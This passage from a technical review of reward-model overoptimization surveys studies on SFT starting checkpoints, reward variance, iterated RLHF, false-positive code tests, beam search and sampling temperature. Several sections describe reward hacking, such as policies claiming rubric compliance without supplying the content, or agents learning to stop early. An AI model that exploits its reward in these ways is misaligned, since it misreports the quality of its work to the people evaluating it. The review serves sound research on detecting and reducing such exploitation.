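| heavy | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

Going from moderate to heavy fine-tuning raises single-attempt accuracy by 0.6 points but lowers K-attempt accuracy by 3.5 points. The heavily fine-tuned policy starts slightly better but has less to gain from selecting the best of its attempts, even with a perfect reward.

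The choice of fine-tuning examples matters as well as the amount. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares fine-tuning on solutions that take different routes with fine-tuning on similar ones. Before any RL, the policy trained on diverse solutions had a slightly lower average solve rate, but it produced a mix of right and wrong rollouts on more prompts (54.7% versus 46.9%). This gives GRPO more prompts to learn from, because a prompt provides no training signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward.

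Starting RL from an earlier SFT checkpoint can therefore give better results. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, started RL after one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch policy began with lower rewards but settled at the highest level. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trains 3B models on signal-processing mathematics, reports noticeably worse final accuracy when RL starts from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. Both papers plausibly attribute this to lost variety, but neither measures a gold curve. *GUI Exploration Lab* reports training rewards, so a policy that exploited them would look just as successful.

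### Reward variance

Spread in quality helps RL only if the reward model detects it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses to a prompt. If V is its average over the training prompts, they prove that the time t needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

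t ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

The constant c depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. It holds because low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The actual time can be far longer than the bound. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with its own logit, and the reward model scores one 1 and the other 0. Without a KL penalty, a policy that initially gives the rewarded response 10% of the time reaches 50% after 6.6 units of time. One that starts at 0.1% needs 506 units, about 76 times as long. Its initial reward variance is 90 times smaller, which raises the bound only by a factor of 4.5.

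Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ between starting policies of equal quality. They construct two reward models that each favour a different good response, and two groups of policies that each almost never produce one of those responses. Each reward model quickly improves the policies that already produce the response it favours, but can take arbitrarily long to improve the others. Coverage matters again, but here it is coverage of the responses that the reward model favours. The proof assumes that every response has its own logit, which isn't true of real language models.

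In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained several reward models for it. The reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. The team also built a reward model that ranks responses exactly as the gold model does but gives them scores that are closer together.

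| reward | variance | accuracy on the policy's responses | accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| gold | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |
| gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

The squeezed reward model, which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but low in variance, raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward, while an average of variance and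 accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed one lowers the correlation for accuracy.

With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on a proxy than for those trained on the gold reward itself, and could fall. Reward variance thus affects how quickly a policy moves along its curve. With low variance, the peak should come after more training steps, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will be lower or at a different KL distance.

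A second experiment paired four public reward models with starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model produced the largest gain in gold reward depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, so training against it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it. The ranking of two starting policies under one reward model may therefore reverse under another.

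### When the reward model comes from another lineage

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how the match between reward model and policy affects PPO. They trained one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models scored 60.3. Reward models of very different accuracy brought the policy to about the DPO model's score. But the policy scored much lower when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not raise these lower scores to the level of the others.

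Some of the poorly performing reward models with mismatched lineages started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This model has the same pretrained base as the Tulu policy and differs only in its later training, so sharing a pretrained base isn't enough for a reward model to perform well.

The same starting policy gave a different result under best-of-16. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. One possible reason is that best-of-16 moves the policy at most 1.8 nats, so the reward model only has to score ordinary responses from the starting policy, whereas PPO moves further. Another is reward variance, which affects PPO but not best-of-n, because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which approximates the height of the curve's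 peak. Without the rest of the curve, readers can't tell whether a mismatched reward model slowed learning or led to early overoptimization.

Wang and colleagues found that proxies overrate responses from their own model family, but the excess barely changed with n, so it had little effect on which response was selected. The finding therefore gives little reason to avoid a matched reward model.

### Drift away from the SFT samples

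A reward model that fits the starting policy's responses well fits less well as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as distribution shift. A reward model usually can't reproduce the true preferences everywhere, so its training finds the best approximation on responses from the SFT policy. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would be best, and even unlimited comparisons of the SFT policy's responses wouldn't be enough to find it.

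Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. For a pair y and y′, the weight is

w = π(y) π(y′) / (π₀(y) π₀(y′))

This takes no new labels. At the start every weight is 1, and the weights become more uneven as the policy drifts.

The team tested the method on summarization, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model judging each summary against a reference. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, they ran three seeds, each with its own SFT model and comparisons. The SFT models won 17.8% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. After PPO, the average win rate was 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With two rounds of retraining, the average was 73.6% and the standard deviation was 1.7 points. The differences between starting policies seem to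 shrink during optimization, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

It is less clear that the weights produced the improvement. To keep them from varying too much, the method raises them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as probable would get a weight of only 1.1. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT policy. In a single-seed comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference had 67.5%, and the full method had 71.7%. Nearly two thirds of the gain came without retraining the reward model. No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining gain could come from the weights or from a fresh reward model having different errors.

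### Where each round of iterated training starts

In *iterated* training, developers repeat the whole procedure in rounds, and the latest policy writes each round's new pairs of responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three ways to choose the policy that begins each round:

- *From SFT* goes back to the fine-tuned checkpoint.
- *Take last* continues from the previous round's final policy.
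- *Interpolation* averages the weights with which the previous round began and ended, giving the end weights a share η. With η = 1 this is the same as take last.

The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion labelled the data. Each round used comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO at temperature 1 with a cap of 256 tokens. The team ran four rounds, with eight seeds for nearly every method, and measured gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions.

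Restarting from the SFT checkpoint gave the highest gold reward across KL distances, especially when the reward model was trained on the pooled comparisons from all rounds. In the first round, the gold reward fell to negative values beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from SFT kept a positive gold reward beyond that distance. These distances are very large, since responses have at most 256 tokens and 200 nats is therefore at least 0.78 nats per token. The KL penalty did little to prevent such drift because its coefficient of 0.0001 deducts only 0.02 from the reward at 200 nats.

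Restarting from SFT still benefits from the earlier rounds. The new comparisons come from the previous policy's outputs, so the new reward model can learn to penalize that policy's exploits. The fresh policy then trains against this better reward model without having learned the exploits itself.

The other two methods, interpolation and take-last, started later rounds far from the SFT policy, so their curves have no low-KL part. Interpolation improved with each round but hadn't caught up with the SFT restarts by round four. The take-last method overoptimized again in round two, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

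Some of the gap between take last and the best runs arises because the take-last reward models were trained on a fixed-size sample of the comparisons rather than all of them. But policies restarted from SFT with the same sampling improved in every round, so sampling can't explain take last's failure. Round two gives the cleanest comparison because both methods have the same history up to that point. From round three on, each method's reward models are trained on responses from its own policies, so the proxy differs as well as the starting policy.

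Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy after prolonged optimization. Razin and colleagues' theorem may explain why this would be hard to reverse. If a policy gives nearly the same response every time, almost any reward model will have low reward variance on its outputs, so training with even a much better reward model will barely change the policy. The new comparisons would also be between similar responses, so the reward model would learn little from them about better ones. The KL penalty doesn't pull the policy back towards SFT either, because it measures distance from the policy at the start of the current round. Averaging the weights helped most seeds, but those that had overoptimized strongly still didn't recover.

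The methods' ranking may depend on the proxy reward model. Interpolation gained a lot from the larger one, and the team suspects that with more rounds it could match or beat restarting from SFT. Stopping each round before the gold score peaks would presumably help interpolation too.

### Starting with more fine-tuning, or none

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compares RL after SFT with RL applied directly to an instruction-tuned model. The models were trained to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. Automated measures scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability and faithfulness to the description.

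For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT raised final syntactic quality from 0.664 to 0.926. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it made no significant difference to syntax or readability and lowered faithfulness by 0.032. Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT is necessary for Llama in their setup and largely redundant for Qwen. They suggest that without SFT, Llama's diagrams were all so poor that comparing them gave little training signal for RL.

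The figure of 0.262 comes from one of six reward functions, each with a single run per starting point. With a second, mathematically identical function, SFT's syntactic advantage was only 0.030. Llama scored higher without SFT under two of the others, and the average advantage across all six is 0.037. The scores also exclude invalid diagrams, which hides part of SFT's contribution. With the function that produced the 0.030 advantage, Llama generated 101 valid diagrams out of 105 with SFT and 39 without it. SFT may well help Llama, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

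In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven SFT datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples. Accuracy in mathematics and programming rose with dataset size, and new prompts helped more than extra responses to the same prompts. The team then ran the same mathematics RL from two of these models and from a third model fine-tuned by DeepSeek. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the gap between the team's own two models shrank from 6.6 points before RL to 1.6 after.

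Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger SFT model still gives better results after RL, but the remaining gap is small. Sampling noise alone gives each AIME score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is about 1 point. Variation between training runs would add to that.

These results are compatible with the evidence for starting RL from an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy after SFT kept improving until about the fifth epoch, but the RL comparison varied the training data, not the number of epochs. A larger dataset can improve average quality without making a model's responses less varied, whereas repeating a small dataset may improve quality and also make responses less varied.

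### The missing gold curves

Among these experiments, only Wolf and colleagues plot gold reward against KL for different starting checkpoints. Razin and colleagues plot gold and proxy rewards by epoch when they vary the reward model, but give only the total gains when they vary the starting policy across model families. Ackermann and colleagues plot gold reward against KL for different training methods and penalties, not for different amounts of SFT. The other comparisons of SFT report training reward or task performance. Rombach and colleagues' final score uses the same measures as the reward, so it can't reveal overoptimization of those measures.

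No published study seems to have both varied SFT data or epochs and plotted gold reward against proxy reward during optimization. One of the few that come close, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reports reward hacking when RL starts from a base model or an early SFT checkpoint. In its example, RL without SFT raises the reward while the success rate stays flat or low. Too little fine-tuning may therefore carry a risk that measuring only the training reward would not reveal.

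*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) varies the SFT data for agents that work through a command line. Policies fine-tuned on narrow and on diverse data performed about equally well before RL but differed substantially after it. In another experiment, RL improved scores on tasks like those in training but lowered performance on other tasks, mainly because agents learned to stop early. Starting from diverse SFT data, with everything else unchanged, improved performance after RL. The paper's explanation is that a policy able to solve the training tasks has less need of shortcuts. In the three-kind example, such a policy has a higher rate of good responses, g.

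Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also teach a policy to exploit the reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two starting points for RL on science questions with rubrics. One policy learned by SFT from answers a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubric. The other learned by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities guide each token. After 600 steps of RL, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the SFT-started policy's responses and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. Many of the SFT-started policy's flagged responses claimed to meet the rubric without supplying the content. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the SFT-started policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled policy's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

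The first policy's flagged responses thus lost an average of 0.57 points each. The regrading may miss other exploits because it uses the same judge and excludes the unflagged responses. It also covers only the checkpoint at step 600, so it measures the proxy-gold gap at that step but doesn't show when the gold reward peaked.

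## Best-of-n experiments with checkable answers

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with thorough tests provide a gold reward of 1 or 0 without a second reward model. The gold reward therefore can't share the proxy's learned errors, whereas in Gao and colleagues' design it may. It also doesn't need recentering, because 60% correct means the same thing for every starting policy. The proxy can be a reward model or an incomplete set of tests. Best-of-n suits these experiments because experimenters can vary the starting policy or the temperature without adding the noise of a training run.

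Even these gold rewards have faults. A check of the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches it by luck, and tests for code can have bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, dropped 28 tasks from one programming benchmark because every solution from every model that passed the standard tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a fault in how the grading code handled large numbers.

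### A ceiling from wrong code that passes

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. The tests supplied with each benchmark were the proxy, and much larger sets of hidden tests were the gold measure. For each model they used at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, sampled at temperature 0.8. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that also rounded each number down to an integer passed the standard tests, which contained only integers, but failed the hidden tests.

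Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Among solutions that passed the standard tests, the share that failed the extended tests fell almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose, across several model families.

Resampling can't remove false positives. Suppose a model solves a task with probability r per attempt, and a fraction f of its wrong solutions pass the standard tests, as do all of its correct ones. The probability that a passing solution is correct is then

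r / (r + f(1 − r))

The attempts are independent, so this probability is the same whether the first pass comes on attempt 1 or attempt 1,000. More attempts only make it more likely that some solution passes. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the average of this fraction over the tasks. Exploits and good responses tie here, so their ratio never changes, unlike in the three-kind example from the theory section, where exploits outscored good responses and eventually displaced them.

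Stroebl and colleagues summarize Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval by dividing the tasks into two groups. The model succeeds on 87% of attempts at the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and on 13% of attempts at the rest. A quarter of its wrong solutions pass the tests. A hypothetical stronger model, for comparison, could have 80% of the tasks in its easy group and succeed on 95% of attempts at those and 20% at the others, with a quarter of its wrong solutions still passing.

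| attempts | Llama: passes (%) | Llama: correct (%) | stronger model: passes (%) | stronger model: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 82 | 64 | 93 | 85 |
| 5 | 95 | 70 | 98 | 88 |
| 10 | 99 | 71 | 100 | 89 |
| unlimited | 100 | 72 | 100 | 89 |

Llama never reaches the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy, but anyone who used the standard tests as the gold reward would conclude that it had caught up after ten attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found the same for several real models compared with GPT-4o.

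They speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. The example shows that the trend can be explained without this, because both models have the same f and Llama's ceiling is lower only because it writes fewer correct solutions to compete with the false positives. Testing the speculation would require comparing the models' f on each task. Test quality also matters a great deal, as the trend was steeper on the tasks where more than a tenth of passing solutions were wrong (70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis).

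### Why the best number of attempts was so low

The paper's best-known result is that the number of attempts that earns the most reward is often below 10, even though accuracy in the table keeps rising with more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for returning a correct solution, 0 for returning nothing because no attempt had passed, and −c for returning a wrong one. With c = 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough c, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

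In the Llama example with c = 1, the average reward is 0.45 after one attempt, 0.47 after two, and 0.44 after five. After two attempts nearly every easy task has a passing solution, so further attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where 63% of passing solutions are wrong.

This peak depends on the option of returning nothing. If the model had to submit a solution to every task, a task with no passing solution would also count as wrong, and more attempts could only help. In that case, incomplete tests that never reject correct code can limit how high the gold curve rises but can't make it fall. A reward model with graded scores can make it fall, because it may rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Yu and colleagues used a proxy of this kind in their experiments with grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose and then fell.

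The best number of attempts also varied between models, and nobody has explained why. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best number was much higher when c was small. Starting accuracy therefore doesn't determine the best number by itself.

### Easy and hard for a particular model

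In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied search guided by a graded proxy, a *process reward model* that scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

They trained their first process reward model on public labels for GPT-4's solutions, and even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspected that PaLM's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, so they trained a new reward model on PaLM's solutions. They labeled each step with an estimate of how often PaLM reached the correct answer when it continued from there. This fits Malik and colleagues' later finding that a reward model can fail on a policy from a different lineage even if it scores well on benchmarks.

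The researchers defined difficulty relative to the starting model. They drew 2,048 solutions to each problem, calculated the share that were correct, and sorted the problems by that share into five equal groups. A problem in the easiest group for one model might be in the fourth group for another. These groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the benchmark's own difficulty labels did.

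The team compared best-of-n with *beam search*, which applies the proxy at every step. It samples N first steps, keeps the highest-scoring N/M, samples M continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. For the same number of finished solutions, beam search optimizes the proxy harder than best-of-n.

As the budget grew from 4 to 256 solutions, beam search became less accurate on the two easiest groups of problems, while best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the third and fourth groups, and neither made much progress on the hardest group. Some of the solutions beam search found ended with repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The researchers think the reward model already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further search only amplifies its quirks. In their view, correct solutions to harder problems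 are rare, and guidance at each step helps to find one.

Best-of-n may have been stable on easy problems partly because of how they selected the answer. They added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A wrong answer that appears once with a very high score can then lose to a correct answer that appears fifty times with ordinary scores, whereas it could win if they picked the single highest-scoring solution.

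In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted MATH problems by how many of ten samples from Qwen2.5-3B were correct. They then compared best-of-128, which picks the single highest-scoring solution, with a majority vote over 128 answers. They used two reward models, one that scored whole answers and one that scored steps.

| difficulty for the policy | problems | majority vote (%) | best-of-128, whole-answer scores (%) | best-of-128, step scores (%) |
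|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models impair performance on easy problems. Much of the contrast with hard problems comes from using majority voting as the baseline, since a majority vote almost always succeeds on a problem the policy gets right nine times out of ten and almost always fails on one it rarely gets right. The relevant baseline for overoptimization is the accuracy of a single sample, which is around 90% or more in the easiest group. Compared with that baseline, the whole-answer reward model improved accuracy in the easiest group, while selecting from 128 samples with the step-level model brought no gain and may have slightly reduced accuracy.

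The ceiling for weak models keeps a weaker model behind a stronger one only if the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weaker one's accuracy among selected solutions, which depends on the proxy and on the gap between the models. The ceiling can therefore hold even though Snell and colleagues found that, on problems where a small model had some success, extra sampling and search could let it beat a model 14 times larger that used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better in their study too.

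### Wider beams in later studies

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on eight open models with 7B to 235B parameters, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two.

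The beam search used no reward model. It kept the partial solutions to which the starting model gave the highest probability, so changing the starting model also changed the proxy. The result is a reason for caution about using a model's own confidence as a proxy, but it doesn't test the claim about process reward models. The difficulty measure also averages over all eight models, so it isn't relative to any one starting policy.

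Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of proxy directly in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. Three models of 7B to 8B parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects at temperature 0.7. At each step, a beam search of width k generated k continuations of each of k partial solutions and used the proxy to choose among the k² candidates.

| policy | proxy | accuracy at width 1 (%) | accuracy at width 4 (%) |
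|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | own confidence | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | own confidence | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B | own confidence | 42.4 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | process reward model | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | process reward model | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | process reward model | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With the process reward model, the weakest policy, Mistral, gained the most. This agrees with the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, in which larger policies gained less. But the process reward model was built on Mistral 7B, so Mistral may have gained more because it matched the proxy well. The declines with the confidence proxy are also less certain than they look, because the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, although differences between subjects account for some of that error.

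Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast by *overestimation*. Suppose that one of n candidates is correct and scores Δ higher on average than the others, and that every score contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a bonus of roughly τ√(2 log(n − 1)). This bonus exceeds Δ once n is larger than

1 + exp(Δ² / 2τ²)

A modest improvement in the proxy raises the limit a lot. The limit is below 3 candidates when Δ/τ = 1 and rises to 16, which corresponds to a beam width of 4, when Δ/τ = 2.33.

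The formula doesn't establish that search hurts beyond this limit, although the researchers expect it to. At 16 candidates with Δ/τ = 2.33, search still picks the correct candidate about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The limit arises because the model has exactly one correct candidate at every n, so every added candidate is wrong. If each added candidate had the same chance of being correct, accuracy would keep rising with n, because independent Gaussian noise doesn't produce a peak. The paper also describes the limit as a conservative bound on the safe width, which is a sounder interpretation. The experiment didn't test the formula's numbers either, because the team inferred the limits from the accuracy results and did not measure Δ and τ.

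Neither study confirms or overturns the finding that beam search against a process reward model gets worse on easy problems. Agarwal and colleagues used a different proxy, while Dalal and colleagues stopped at width 4 because of cost and did not divide the questions by difficulty.

### More rare mistakes at higher temperatures

Li and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B as policies. Best-of-n accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. Majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct sample stayed roughly constant, though for Qwen only up to a temperature of about 0.9. Correct answers were still among the samples, but the reward model selected them less often.

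To find out why, the researchers examined the wrong answers to 200 problems, with 16 samples per problem. At higher temperatures the wrong answers were more varied, so each one appeared less often. In a separate analysis, the highest-scoring wrong answer usually appeared fewer than five times among all the samples for its problem. The researchers infer that unusual mistakes lie outside the reward model's training data, and that the model sometimes scores them too highly.

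The drop in accuracy supports this explanation better than the count of rare answers does. If most wrong samples have rare answers, the highest-scoring wrong sample will usually have one too, even if the reward model scores rare and common mistakes alike. The missing baseline is the share of all wrong samples whose answers appeared fewer than five times.

If rare mistakes are the problem, adding up the scores of matching answers should help, because a rare answer has few scores to add. Doing so raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 47% to 53% with the whole-answer reward model, but left it at 62% with the step-level reward model.

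The results for different values of n are less clear. With the whole-answer reward model, Qwen's accuracy was 64% at n = 16, 67% at 32, 66% at 64 and 63% at 128. Another table in the paper gives 67.8% at n = 128 for what appears to be the same setup. The two figures for n = 128 differ by more than the rise or fall around the apparent peak at n = 32.

### When larger budgets favour higher temperatures

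Other experiments seem to support the opposite choice. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, drew 256 samples per problem at each of several temperatures. With majority voting on MATH, low temperatures worked best when there were few samples, and higher ones could do better as the number of samples grew. Beyond about 32 samples, the best temperature range changed slowly.

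The best temperature range also depended on fine-tuning. With 128 samples, the pretrained Mistral 7B came within two percentage points of its best accuracy at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.7. For a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the range was 0.5 to 1.5. Across the models tested on MATH, the midpoint of this range correlated at −0.90 with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at temperature 0.5, so models that were more confident about each token could use higher temperatures. The ranges are rough, since two percentage points is only four of the 200 problems. Still, if an experimenter samples two differently fine-tuned policies at the same temperature, one may be near its best setting and the other far from it.

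Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found a similar pattern for a Mistral 7B policy trained with DPO. Higher temperatures did worse on a single attempt and did better than the standard temperature only on hard problems with many samples. At temperature 1.2, the policy did poorly in nearly every test. They report "best-of-N accuracy" but don't describe a reward model for choosing among the samples, so a problem appears to count as solved if any sample is correct.

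Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models and three benchmarks, and counted a question as solved if at least one of n samples was correct. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak as the temperature changed. The best temperature for a whole benchmark depended on n. Choosing a separate temperature for each n did nearly as well as the best mixture of temperatures, while any fixed temperature fell about 10% behind that mixture for some n.

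Their explanation starts from the chance of solving a question in n samples, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance of solving it in one. An extra sample adds most when P is close to 1/n. With 100 samples, the model will almost certainly solve a question with P = 0.5 at any reasonable temperature, and will almost certainly fail one with P = 0.00001. The best temperature for 100 samples is therefore the one that works best on questions the model solves about once in 100 tries, so it again depends on how difficult the questions are for the starting model.

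### A perfect checker and an imperfect one

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues because the experiments measure different things. With a perfect checker, one correct sample is enough, and wrong samples only waste computation. A wrong sample does harm when a reward model scores it above the correct ones. Raising the temperature can make both correct samples and these high-scoring wrong samples more common.

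Suppose that raising the temperature on a hard problem increases the share of correct solutions from 10% to 12%, and the share of wrong solutions that outscore every correct one from 0.1% to 1%. All other solutions are wrong and score low.

| temperature | success with a perfect checker, n = 16 | accuracy with the reward model, n = 16 | best n with the reward model | accuracy at that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
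| lower | 81% | 80% | 44 | 95% |
| higher | 87% | 74% | 20 | 76% |

The higher temperature does better with the perfect checker but worse with the reward model. It also makes the peak occur at less than half the n. If the higher temperature had left the rate of high-scoring mistakes at 0.1%, it would have done better with both.

Majority voting lies between the two, since it uses no reward model but a wrong answer can still win if enough samples share it. It resists the scattered errors that appear at high temperatures because they rarely produce the same answer. This may be why voting stayed accurate in Li and colleagues' experiments at temperatures where best-of-n was already losing accuracy.

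Du and colleagues also looked for the best temperatures on MBPP, a programming benchmark, and treated its standard tests as a perfect reward. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong code could pass these tests. The best temperature ranges reached 0.9 or higher for all 13 models, but a temperature could score well partly by producing more false positives. Regrading the same samples with the extended tests would show how much false positives affected these ranges.

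None of these studies plots the best n at several temperatures. Li and colleagues varied n and temperature in separate experiments. Stroebl and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, as did Dalal and colleagues. Du and colleagues varied n and temperature together, as did Orly and colleagues, but neither group used a learned proxy. With a perfect checker, success never falls as n grows, so there is no best n.

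The missing experiment would need little new sampling, because Du and colleagues already have 256 solutions to each MATH problem at every temperature they tested. Scoring those solutions once with a reward model would give best-of-n accuracy for every n up to 256, using the same calculation as Gao and colleagues. The curves would be easiest to compare when plotted against n, because the usual KL formula leaves out the temperature term.

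## Temperature and response length in policies trained on a proxy

Best-of-n has one sampling temperature, while reinforcement learning has two. The *rollout temperature* applies to the responses that the policy learns from during training. The *deployment temperature* applies to samples from the finished policy, and in papers it often differs from the rollout temperature.

Policies that look equally varied during training can differ a good deal in use, because the effect of the sampling temperature depends on the rollout temperature. Suppose training stops once the likelier of two tokens has a probability of 0.9 at the rollout temperature, and users then sample at temperature 0.6. The likelier token's probability rises to 0.95 if the rollout temperature was 0.8 and to 0.99 if it was 1.2, so the rarer token appears about a quarter as often in the second case.

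### Rollout temperature with correct-answer rewards

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5B reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science questions and puzzles. The reward came from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or what share of tests a program passed. The team compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 early and late in a long training process. Early on, average reward and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition both fell at 0.6. At 1.2, rewards started lower but rose steadily and overtook those at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better late in training, although a strong policy might be expected to gain more from sampling its most likely answers.

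The team attributes the early failure at a temperature of 0.6 to a lack of variety among the rollouts. It wasn't overoptimization, because the reward fell along with accuracy. A higher temperature only delayed the loss of variety. The team warns that the result may not carry over to other models.

Liu and colleagues, who trained AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, propose a rule that takes the starting policy into account. They ran the same RL training on mathematics at three rollout temperatures and tested each trained policy at temperature 0.6. The table reports the entropy of the next-token distribution at the rollout temperature.

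| rollout temperature | entropy during training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 |
| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 |

Based on these and other trials, the researchers recommend choosing a temperature that keeps this entropy around 0.3. The evidence that a temperature of 0.6 was too low is stronger than the evidence that 1.0 was too high, since results at 0.85 and 1.0 were nearly the same on AIME 2025.

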